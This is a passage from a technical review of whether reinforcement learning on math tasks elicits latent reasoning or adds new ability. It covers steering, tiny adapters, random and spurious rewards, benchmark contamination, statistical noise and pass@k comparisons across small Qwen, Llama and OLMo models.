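The results depended on how the reasoning model was trained. For four models trained with reinforcement learning, steering roughly 5% to 12% of tokens recovered about 76% of the gap between the base and reasoning models on average. For four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, steering recovered 11%. The difference also appears in small models. Steering raised Qwen2.5-0.5B from 25.0% to 43.2% on GSM8K, where its reinforcement-trained version scored 47.0%, and raised Qwen2.5-1.5B from 39.1% to 55.2% on MATH-500, where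 the trained version scored 58.6%. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the guide, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B only rose from 66.5% to 68.1% on MATH-500, where the distilled model scored 93.4%.

Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones. Their controls support the first claim. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH-500. Steering with random vectors of the same size, or at random positions, made the model worse than no steering. Choosing a random category at the right positions recovered 20% to 28% of the gap in the two models they tested. The low figure for distillation is weaker evidence because, as they acknowledge, their way of finding vectors may have failed there.

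The steered model also gets a lot of help from a trained reasoning model, which processes the same text and marks every point at which it would have written something else. In principle, this help could include the answers, although Venhoff and colleagues argue that steering so few tokens cannot pass them on. By a rough count, choosing which 15 tokens to steer in a 300-token solution, and one of 15 categories for each, could carry about 140 bits, and a typical GSM8K answer needs fewer than 20. Nothing indicates that the vectors carry answers in this way. Still, the experiment shows what the base model can do with expert guidance on when to change course, which is more than it can do alone.

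### What a 208-bit update rules out

The 13 trained numbers have 16 bits each, for a total of 208 bits, or 26 bytes. That is about enough to store the text "area = length times width". The rest of TinyLoRA consists of the original weights, random matrices fixed in advance and general-purpose code, which add no mathematical knowledge to the model. Training can only pick one of 2²⁰⁸ possible updates. If the trained model solves a wide range of problems that require many different methods, nearly all the information about those methods must have been in the starting weights.

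This argument is sound, and it applies the reasoning behind excess description length to the update instead of the training data. It also leads to a testable prediction that a small adapter should fall behind full fine-tuning when a task requires more new information than the adapter can hold. *Bits That Count* reports that estimates of this capacity do predict when LoRA falls behind. Independent support comes from experiments on artificial tasks by Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They found that fine-tuning rarely altered a model's underlying abilities and usually just added a thin "wrapper". An ability that seemed lost came back after a few steps of further training.

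The argument only works if the update contains little information, and the share of weights it changes is a poor measure of that. In *A Little Rank Goes a Long Way*, Hazan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attached LoRAs to networks with random, frozen weights, which had no abilities to elicit. By training between 0.5% and 40% of the parameters, they recovered 96% to 100% of the performance of fully trained networks. In a network of 900 million parameters, 0.5% would be 4.5 million parameters, which is plenty for learning a task from scratch.

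Deletion Tuning changes a far smaller share of the weights, but the list of deleted weights for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model still takes up a megabyte after compression, which is enough to hold a textbook. Much of the list may be arbitrary, because training starts from a mask that already deletes some weights, about three-quarters of them because of random noise. But nobody has measured how much of the list matters, so the size of this update cannot prove that the ability was latent. Nor can the size of the edit to 131,072 weights in Qwen3.5-0.8B, unless a short rule describes that edit.

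RandOpt, by contrast, changes every weight, yet picking the best of 5,000 random copies takes only about 12 bits, and picking the best 50 takes about 400. By this measure, RandOpt is better evidence than Deletion Tuning of latent information in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

### What it leaves open

A small update can close most of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one and still fall far short of what the best possible training would achieve. Suppose a model scores 40%, full fine-tuning takes it to 50%, and the best possible training would take it to 80%. A small update that reaches 49.5% has recovered 95% of the measured gap but less than a quarter of the possible gain. The share recovered also depends on the starting model. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, training 196 parameters recovered 87% of the gap for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but only 29%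 for the mathematics specialist of the same size, whose score rose much further with full fine-tuning. The 95% in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities* therefore does not mean that the model already had 95% of what it could learn.

Some of the gap may have little to do with reasoning. Gan and Isola checked this for their 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. Of the points it gained after RandOpt, 19.0 came from problems where the original model had found the right number but written it in the wrong format, and 12.3 came from problems it had answered wrongly. Format therefore accounts for about 61% of the gain. A few bits are easily enough to teach a model where to put its answer or when to stop. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* suggests that the 13 numbers may mostly change the model's style, for example by making it write longer solutions. The problem is milder for steering.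 Venhoff and colleagues used a language model to mark the answers, which makes strict formatting less important, but their base models decoded greedily with a limit of 2,048 tokens, so some of the improvement could come from breaking out of repetition.

A small change can produce behaviour that the model almost never showed before. In the earlier example of a five-step problem, the model could do each step but almost never chose all five correctly. If pushing its activations in one direction makes the right step more likely at every point, then a single 16-bit number that sets the strength of the push could make complete solutions common.

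Lu and colleagues report a possible case of this in larger models. Before Deletion Tuning, Qwen2.5-7B solved 74.0% of the problems in their six mathematics tests at least once in 128 attempts, and afterwards it solved 80.1%. They say the model acquired new capabilities, although their method can only remove weights. Both descriptions can be right if deleting a few weights lets existing parts of the model work together in a new way. (It is also possible that more attempts would have found the missing solutions.)

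A one-kilobyte update to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct recovered most of the gain from full fine-tuning, so nearly all the information behind the trained model's scores was in the weights before this training began. That information may have come from pretraining or from Alibaba's instruction tuning. The evidence for smaller models is more limited and comes mainly from RandOpt, but it points the same way. None of these experiments shows that the starting model could already solve the problems in practice, and we can't tell from the size of the update whether training improved the model's reasoning or its formatting.

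## Could the gain be noise, memorised answers or an effect of any reward?

A higher score after training may have little to do with reasoning. The gain may be random noise, or the model may have recalled answers from its pretraining data. Almost any reward might also have raised the score.

### Luck

One year's AIME has 30 problems, so a model that scores 40% has solved 12. The standard error measures how far such a score typically lies from the model's true success rate on problems of this kind. For a single run it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate and n is the number of problems. That gives 2.2 points for 50% on MATH-500 and 8.9 points for 40% on AIME, so two equally good models can easily differ by two or three AIME problems.

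This error comes partly from chance in the attempts and partly from the choice of problems. Suppose a model always solves 9 of the 30 problems, solves 6 of them half the time and never solves the other 15. It averages 40%, and its score varies by about 4.1 points from run to run because of the six uncertain problems. Averaging 16 attempts per problem cuts that variation to 1.0 point. But the average also depends on which 30 problems were chosen, which adds an error of 8.0 points that more attempts cannot reduce. Because the two errors combine as squares, the extra attempts reduce the total only from 8.9 to 8.0 points. Even a score averaged over many attempts can therefore be a poor predictor of the model's score on next year's contest.

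Researchers can remove much of the second error by testing two models on the same problems and comparing their answers problem by problem, as in McNemar's test. Suppose training raises a MATH-500 score from 50% to 54%. If the two scores came from separate sets of problems, the difference would have a standard error of 3.2 points, so the gain could easily be luck. If the problems were the same, and training corrected 30 answers and spoiled 10, the gain is probably real, because a fair coin would split 40 tosses at least that unevenly only about once in 450 tries. If training had instead corrected 110 answers and spoiled 90, the scores would be the same, but a coin would split 200 tosses at least that unevenly about 18% of the time.

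Choosing the best saved version of a model by its test score can make luck look like a gain. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the starting model of *Tina* and Open-RS, Hochlehnert and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs of AIME24. If training had no effect, the best of 10 versions tested once each would score on average 7.4 points above its true average, and the best of 17 would score 8.6 points above. Retesting the chosen version would reveal this error, but not whether the version happens to suit AIME24's 30 problems, so it is safer to choose the version using other problems or to decide in advance when to stop training.

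Results also vary between training runs. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained the same model 16 times on the same written attempts, with rewards assigned at random. The best run raised the model's accuracy from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain was only 4.5 percentage points.

### Retesting the small reasoning models

Hochlehnert and colleagues first measured how much a model's scores vary when the model stays the same. They tested six models with 1.5 billion parameters and three with 7 billion, running each 20 times with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the software's random choices). The six smaller models were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and five that other groups had built from it with reinforcement learning. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME24 and 13 on AMC23. Even after averaging over several seeds, an Open-RS model's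 AIME24 score varied by up to 8 points between computing clusters.

They then compared a larger group of models under the same set-up, with ten seeds for AIME and AMC23 and three for MATH-500. The table shows average scores for the starting model and most of the models built from it.

| Model | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 | 22.3 | 71.5 | 84.9 |
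| Open-RS (three models) | 28.9–31.3 | 21.3–24.7 | 69.2–75.0 | 84.1–85.1 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 72.5 | 86.6 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 | 24.0 | 79.5 | 86.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 78.8 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 76.2 | 87.8 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues credit only DeepScaleR with robust gains. They describe II-Thought and FastCuRL as overfitted because these models' gains on AIME24 did not carry over significantly to AIME25. But FastCuRL seems less different from DeepScaleR than they claim. It gained 7.6 points on AIME24 and 4.7 on AIME25, and random variation between attempts gives each ten-run AIME average a standard error of only one or two points. Open-RS more clearly lacks robust gains, since none of its three models gained more than 2.6 points on either AIME set.

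Reinforcement learning applied directly to base models produced larger gains, but mostly on older tests. Oat-Zero, which was trained this way from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, improved on that model's score from 51.7% to 73.5% on MATH-500 but only from 5.7% to 6.7% on AIME25. The 7-billion-parameter LIMR model gained 10 points on AIME24 and lost about one on AIME25. The 10-point gain, averaged over ten runs, is too large to be explained by chance variation between runs. AIME25 may have been too hard for these models. Memorisation is another possible explanation, since Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in 2024 and its training data could have included that year's contest but not the 2025 one.

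### Answers the model has seen before

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for memorised answers by giving models only the beginning of a problem. Given the opening words of one MATH-500 problem, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the question, about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B continued with a different question.

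The table shows how often each model completed a problem word for word from its first 60%.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME24 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME25 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the last 40% of each problem missing, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still correctly answered 53.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen scored 2.0% and Llama 1.0%.

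These results are hard to explain unless Qwen's training data contained many of the test problems, probably with solutions. That makes its MATH-500 scores suspect, but the model does not necessarily answer every familiar problem from memory. It may also be able to solve problems it has memorised. The models in the table are also larger than those most relevant here, and smaller models may have memorised less.

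Researchers should run contamination tests before post-training. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that detection scores mostly fall after reinforcement learning, so a model that passes after post-training may still have been trained on the benchmark.

### Rewards that contain no answers

A strange result in *Spurious Rewards*, by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), made contamination central to the debate about elicitation. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps on the DeepScaleR problems and varied only what earned a reward between runs. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training, and the table shows the gains in percentage points.

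| What earned the reward | MATH-500 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|
| A correct answer | +29.1 | +15.3 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 | +10.2 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 | +10.2 |
| Any answer in the required box | +13.8 | +10.3 |

For the wrong-answer reward, the researchers kept only the training problems where the model's most common answer was wrong, then rewarded the model for giving that answer. Under the coin-toss reward, each attempt had a 50% chance of earning a point, whatever it contained.

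Llama and OLMo2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse under the coin-toss and wrong-answer rewards. Small Qwen models gained less from the coin-toss reward than large ones did. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took more than 100 steps to improve with it and gained only 4.9 points on AMC. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B improved with every reward except the coin toss. Shao and colleagues suggest that larger models retain more knowledge from pretraining, which this kind of training can bring out.

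Correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME25, where the other rewards changed the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The gains on older tests may also be overstated. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that the paper's baselines were too low, and Wu and colleagues found that much of the gain on MATH-500 disappeared when they tested the starting model without a chat template, the set of markers that separates a user's message from the model's reply.

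Whatever remains of the gain is unusually strong evidence of elicitation. A coin toss contains no mathematics. Mao and colleagues prove that a random reward has zero mutual information with whether an answer is correct, given the problem and the training so far. In other words, someone could swap the answer key for a false one and the training would proceed in exactly the same way. The improvement must come from what was already in the model, perhaps with some help from the wording of the training problems. (Their proof also requires that nobody uses correct answers to decide when to stop or which run to keep.)

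But the same result weakens the case that the model had a latent ability to reason. If rewards assigned by coin toss can produce about three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards, most of that gain may not depend on rewarding good reasoning. The training may have brought out a better way of solving problems, a habit of finishing answers properly, or memorised solutions.

### Why random rewards can raise a score

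One possible explanation is the model's habit of writing code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it couldn't run the code. Shao and colleagues found that 60.9% of the answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without. After training with spurious rewards, over 90% of the model's answers included code. The team also raised the model's score by prompting it to write code or by rewarding code directly, so the habit seems to help and is not just more common on easy problems.

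But this habit cannot explain the whole gain. If the model used code in every answer, and its answers with code were only as accurate as before, it would score 60.9%, which is 11.5 points above its starting score and about half the gain from random rewards. Either the answers with code also became more accurate, or something else changed.

It is also unclear why random rewards would strengthen any habit. They raise and lower the probability of each kind of answer equally often, so the effects should cancel on average. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the failure to cancel to clipping, the limit of about 20% that GRPO places on changes in probability. Once a token's probability passes that limit, rewards can no longer move it further in the same direction, but they can still move it back. Under random rewards, clipping therefore pulls the probability back towards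 its old value.

This pull is lopsided for tokens that are already very likely. It lowers a token with a probability of 50% if the token passes 60%, and raises it if it drops below 40%. A token at 85% would have to pass 102% to be pulled down, which is impossible, so it can only be pulled up. Over many updates, this could make the model's most likely habits even more likely.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. When they trained the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This comparison leaves the question open, because the rest of the update should average out to zero, while even a small bias from clipping accumulates. Their experiments are more convincing. With random rewards, the MATH-500 score often rose when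 clipping was off and sometimes fell when it was on.

*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) likewise reports gains without clipping, although its rewards favoured certain formats and lengths rather than being random. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that, under random rewards, two algorithms designed to follow the true average effect of the reward left the model's performance flat, while GRPO improved the model with one random seed and made it worse with another. Some of the published gains may therefore be due to chance drift during training.

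### Were the models recalling answers?

Wu and colleagues argue that random rewards mainly help a model retrieve memorised answers. To test this, they generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, with 5 or 10 steps and answers such as 8586.00036544592. For each length, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others. Correct rewards steadily improved the model until it beat the starting model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains that faded on the longer problems, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

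The experiment shows that random rewards do not help on every task, but it is weaker evidence that they work through memory. The new problems are more recent than those in MATH-500, but they also need long decimal calculations instead of competition methods, and the reward gave partial credit for near misses. A model that had gained a useful habit for competition problems might not have improved on these problems either. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) instead links such odd results to how well a model already fits the task.

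In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked inside the model for signs that it was recalling memorised answers. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with wrong rewards, the probability it assigned to the correct answers on MATH-500 rose, while the probability it assigned to the text as a whole fell. Llama and OLMo2 did not show this pattern. The researchers traced the effect mainly to layers 18 to 20. When they restored the original weights of one component in those layers, accuracy fell from 98% to 86% on a set of problems they suspected the model had memorised, but hardly changed on other problems.

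Yan and colleagues chose the suspected problems because the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards. Yet in this test the original model solved 78% of them. The researchers attribute this to existing contamination, but many of the first failures could also have been due to chance or the test settings.

A later check gives a better idea of how much recall matters. Researchers trained a detector for memorised problems and used it to decide when to weaken 50 of the neurons involved. With this intervention, the model failed on 19 of the 128 MATH-500 problems it had newly solved after training. Under McNemar's test, a one-sided loss of that size is very unlikely to be chance. The loss is consistent with recall on some problems, but the model still solved the other 109. Either recall explains only a small part of the gain, or these neurons account for only a small part of the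 model's recall.

Yan and colleagues found a weaker sign of memorisation in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. On 38 problems the model was suspected of having memorised, restoring the original weights in the same layers cut the number solved from 15 to 1. Mixing weights from two versions of a model can also damage it in other ways, so this result needs the same check on problems the model has not memorised.

Chen and colleagues conclude that contamination does not account for the improvements. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, distilled from R1, with random rewards and no clipping. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also have seen the test, made no similar gain. But they also report that both the original Llama and its teacher show signs of contamination on MATH-500, so the distilled model's gain cannot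 rule out memorisation. The Qwen result shows only that having seen the test is not enough to produce such a gain.

### Gains on problems nobody had published

Mao and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by generating new word problems similar to those in GSM8K. They trained saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different stages of its development, using either correct or random rewards.

| Stage of OLMo-2-7B | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
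|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining (34 billion tokens) | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| End of pretraining (3.9 trillion tokens) | +79.5 | +4.3 |
| Soon after the start of mid-training | not compared here | +26.8 |

The last gain cannot come from memorised answers to these problems, but the model may have trained on similar ones, because mid-training includes curated, task-focused text. The gain is also unreliable, since four of the eight runs produced nearly all of it. Across twelve versions of the model from mid-training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in only three.

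Chen and colleagues proposed that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. They calculate that if c of the G attempts in a group are correct, the correct attempts lose an average of c(G − c)/G in reinforcement under a random reward, compared with a perfect one. With 16 attempts, the loss is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. But it is also 1.75 if only 2 are correct, so the average loss alone cannot explain why weak models fail to benefit.

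Mao and colleagues tested whether the quality of the attempts was the cause. They trained two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one from mid-training, on the same attempts with the same random rewards. When the pretraining version had written the attempts, it gained 0.6 points on average and the mid-training version gained 4.5. When the mid-training version had written them, the pretraining version gained 2.9 points and the mid-training version gained 13.7. So what the model had already learned affected the result, even when the training material was the same.

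Mao and colleagues also replaced the training problems with random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs raised a mid-training version's score on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the prompt contained only random tokens, no run exceeded 23%. Models can't learn arithmetic from random tokens, so the successful runs must have changed how the model used abilities it already had. The researchers accept that the change may be superficial, such as producing answers more reliably.

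*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes the cause of these gains as an open question, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping. Random rewards seem to explain little of the gain in small models. Mao and colleagues found that SmolLM2-1.7B improved substantially with correct rewards but little with random ones. The format reward is a stronger alternative explanation, since it produced most of the gain that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B made on MATH-500 when trained on the single sail problem.

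A model can have latent ability even if random rewards barely improve it. At the end of its pretraining, OLMo-2 gained almost nothing from random rewards on average, but 500 steps of training with correct rewards raised its score from 2.5% to about 82%. Training with correct rewards can find and reinforce rare successes, which random rewards reinforce only by chance.

### Controls

Each explanation predicts a different result if researchers change the test or the reward.

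| Possible cause of the gain | Control | Result that supports this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Luck in the test | Repeat the attempts and compare models problem by problem | The gain shrinks or disappears |
| Choice of the best version or run | Choose on separate problems and report every training run | The average gain is much smaller than the best |
| Memorised answers | Use new problems of similar difficulty, and try partial prompts on the starting model | The gain appears only on problems the model may have seen |
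| Format or unfinished answers | Reward any readable answer | The gain is nearly as large as with correct rewards |
| An effect of almost any reward | Assign rewards at random in several runs | The average gain is nearly as large as with correct rewards |
| A habit such as writing code | Prompt for the habit without training | The prompt gives a similar gain |

Repeating the experiment on another model family helps test several of these explanations, because Qwen's behaviour and training data are unusual. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for small tests such as AIME, but this accounts only for random variation in the model's answers. Evaluating a cheap training method also requires repeating the training several times. At $9 per run, ten runs would cost less than $100.

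The most informative comparison trains copies of the same model with three kinds of reward (for correct answers, at random, and for format only) and tests them on newly written problems. Memorised answers cannot explain an improvement on these problems, and any consistent advantage from rewarding correct answers over the other two must come from rewarding correctness. That advantage could still come from making existing skills more reliable, so the comparison cannot show that the model learned anything new.

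## Does training add problems the starting model could not solve?

To test whether training added anything new, researchers give the starting model hundreds of attempts at each problem and check whether it ever solves the ones the trained model solves. They usually compare the two models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

### How the test works

The obvious way to measure pass@4 is to make four attempts at each problem and count the problems with at least one success, but the result depends heavily on luck. Researchers therefore make more attempts than they need. If c of n attempts at a problem are correct, they calculate

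pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and average the result over all problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only wrong answers. With 2 correct answers in 10 attempts, there are 210 ways to choose four attempts, and 70 of them contain no correct answer, so pass@4 is 1 − 70/210, or 67%. Simply putting the observed success rate of 20% into 1 − 0.8⁴ gives 59%, and this shortcut is too low on average.

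When k equals n, a problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeded. One success in 1,024 attempts then counts as much as 1,000.

Suppose a starting model solves 80% of the problems in a test, each in 1% of its attempts, and never solves the rest. After training, it solves 60% of the problems on every attempt and never solves the others.

| Attempts (k) | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
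| 1 | 0.8% | 60% |
| 16 | 12% | 60% |
| 64 | 38% | 60% |
| 138 | 60% | 60% |
| 256 | 74% | 60% |
| 1,024 | 80% | 60% |

The curves cross at about 138 attempts. Training has made the model 75 times as accurate on a single attempt, but with more than about 138 attempts it solves fewer problems than the starting model. The curve can't easily show whether the trained model never solves the other problems or solves them very rarely. If it could still solve each of them in 0.01% of its attempts, 256 attempts would find a solution to only 2.5% of them, and its curve would look almost the same.

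### The evidence for sharpening

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this kind of crossing central to the debate with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RLVR in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they mainly used Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They generally allowed 128 attempts per problem on the larger tests and 1,024 on AIME24 and AMC23.

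The trained models scored higher when k was small, but the starting models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which were among those 23.

Longer training made the loss worse. The next table shows Qwen2.5-7B's results on 821 competition problems that it had not trained on.

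| GRPO steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR helps a model find solutions it could already produce, but doesn't give it new ways of reasoning. They found that the starting model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved more problems than its base model at every k they tested, as one would expect if the teacher had supplied something new.

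The crossings are less uniform than this summary suggests. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, and all six trained models scored slightly higher than the starting model on MATH-500 at pass@256 (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). In a published list covering about 50 programming problems, one trained model failed four that its starting model could solve, but solved one that the starting model could not.

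### Lucky guesses and bad reasoning

A model can get an answer right by luck, and more attempts make this more likely. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. A model that has narrowed down the possibilities would succeed more often. Some of the problems that a starting model is counted as solving at large k may therefore be ones it cannot do.

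Yue and colleagues addressed the objection that the starting model might be guessing. They removed AIME24 problems that a model could guess without working, then read the solutions to the hardest ones that remained. The starting model had reached the right answer on seven. Of the six they could judge, five had at least one sound solution. The same was true of 24 out of 25 hard GSM8K problems. They also found crossings in programming, where a program has to pass a set of tests and guessing rarely works. These checks make it unlikely that guessing explains everything, but six AIME problems are too few to measure how much it contributes.

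*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which applies the pass@K formula but counts an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the chain of thought are right. The two measures can give very different results. For example, if 20 of 1,024 attempts reach the right answer but only one does so by sound reasoning, pass@128 is about 93% and CoT-Pass@128 is 12.5%.

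One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which another group had trained from it with reinforcement learning. On ordinary pass@k, which checks only the final answer, the starting model caught up as the number of attempts grew. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME24 and AIME25 up to 1,024 attempts. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the starting model found sound solutions within a few attempts, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

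Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to grade the reasoning because there were far too many solutions to read by hand. They had it grade each solution several times, applied three different voting rules, and checked some difficult cases themselves. Grading errors still matter at large k, because a problem counts as solved if the model accepts even one flawed solution.

Their result is good evidence that reinforcement learning improves reasoning as well as answers. They also prove that GRPO favours sound reasoning on average if sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does. But elicitation alone could make sound reasoning more frequent. The lasting gap on AIME25 is better evidence that training added something new, though the gap could also appear if the starting model can already write sound solutions but does so less than once in 1,024 attempts.

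### Token limits and chance

Some published crossings may not be real. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) points out that pass@k values for neighbouring k come from the same attempts, so separate error bars cannot establish that two curves cross. Yang's test requires the trained model to be significantly ahead at some k and significantly behind at a larger one, using a margin of error that covers the whole curve at once.

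Yang tested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, at token limits from about 3,000 to 16,000. Only one passed, narrowly, and it failed after a correction for the number of comparisons. The other crossings may still be real, because by Yang's estimate, a test with 1,000 problems and 256 attempts at each would detect the loss in one of these models only about a fifth of the time.

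The token limit can also affect whether the curves cross. At a limit of about 8,000 tokens, DeepScaleR's starting model hit the limit in 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 12.2% for DeepScaleR itself, and the curves did not cross. At 32,000 tokens, few attempts were cut off and the starting model overtook DeepScaleR on the same problems, so the shorter limit had hidden some of what the starting model could do.

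### Longer training

Supporters of reinforcement learning can reply that most runs stop too early. Liu, Diao and colleagues tested this in ProRL (2025), a much longer run on the same distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model that *Tina* and DeepScaleR started from. They argue that long training expands what a model can solve. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) write in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* that ProRL's success came on artificial reasoning tasks at which the starting model did badly. Wen and colleagues add that the ProRL team reported new reasoning patterns but acknowledged some loss at large k.

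Yang independently tested ProRL and three other models on competition mathematics. Each model had 128 attempts at each of 1,060 problems, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. None of the problems overlapped with DeepScaleR's training set. The table shows each trained model's lead over its starting model in percentage points.

| Trained model | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (1.5B) | +7.6 | −2.0 |
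| ProRL (1.5B) | +11.4 | −2.1 |
| AceReason (7B) | +5.3 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-OR1 (7B) | +3.7 | −0.1 |

Both small models passed the strict test for a crossing, and neither larger model did. ProRL's long training therefore did not keep its model ahead of the starting model on this kind of mathematics, but this result does not show what the training gained on artificial tasks.

The overall difference combines gains and losses on individual problems. ProRL failed in all 128 attempts on 33 problems that its starting model had solved at least once. The published totals imply that it also solved about 11 problems that the starting model never solved. Chance explains some of these changes, because a model with a 1% success rate has a 28% chance of failing 128 times in a row. But chance can't explain what happened on two AIME problems, each of which the starting model solved in 14 of 128 attempts.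 After training, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other.

On the 33 lost problems, ProRL nearly always finished its answer, and on average more than half of its responses to a problem gave the same wrong result. Yang then chose nine problems that ProRL kept failing and gave it the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to each. It completed the solution correctly only 17% of the time. The training seems to have reinforced some plausible mistakes along with many good solutions.

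In another experiment, Yang trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and tested them on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 attempts at the harder ones. Four copies trained with GRPO fell behind the starting model at around 200 attempts and trailed it by 10 to 17 problems at the end. A copy trained by SFT on 1,405 reference solutions gained about half as much at pass@1 as a typical GRPO copy, but was still 24 problems ahead of the starting model after 4,096 attempts. The GRPO losses are small, and only one of the four crossings passed the strict test. Still, the contrast fits Yue and colleagues' result for distillation, since reference solutions contain information that a reward for correct answers does not.

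Researchers disagree about how to interpret the gains. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that, without outside exploration, RLVR can only exploit, preserve or lose what the starting model already contains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) instead reports that some problems became solvable during training after the starting model had failed them 256 times, although losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains. A proper control would test the starting model again on the same problems. If its success rate on a problem is 0.2%, it has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts and a 40% chance of solving the problem at least once in the next 256, even without training.

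### A model with a known history

Nobody outside the developer knows exactly what a public model's pretraining covered. Zhang, Neubig and Yue avoided this uncertainty by training their own 100-million-parameter models on artificial arithmetic problems. A program generated each problem as a network of quantities that depend on one another, then turned it into a story about, for example, animals in a zoo. The number of arithmetic operations set the difficulty. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

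Pretraining used 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then trained copies of the model with GRPO, each on a different range of difficulty.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the starting model could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 both at that level and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the starting model almost never solved. The largest gain was 42%. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard did not reliably produce these gains.

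Zhang, Neubig and Yue call the range of difficulty where training helps the model's "edge of competence". They argue that the literature conflicts because studies of ordinary mathematics mostly test what pretraining already covered, while studies that find new abilities use tasks that pretraining covered little. This explanation also fits GRPO, which needs occasional successes to learn from. As the model learns to solve problems at the edge reliably, it starts to solve some harder ones too.

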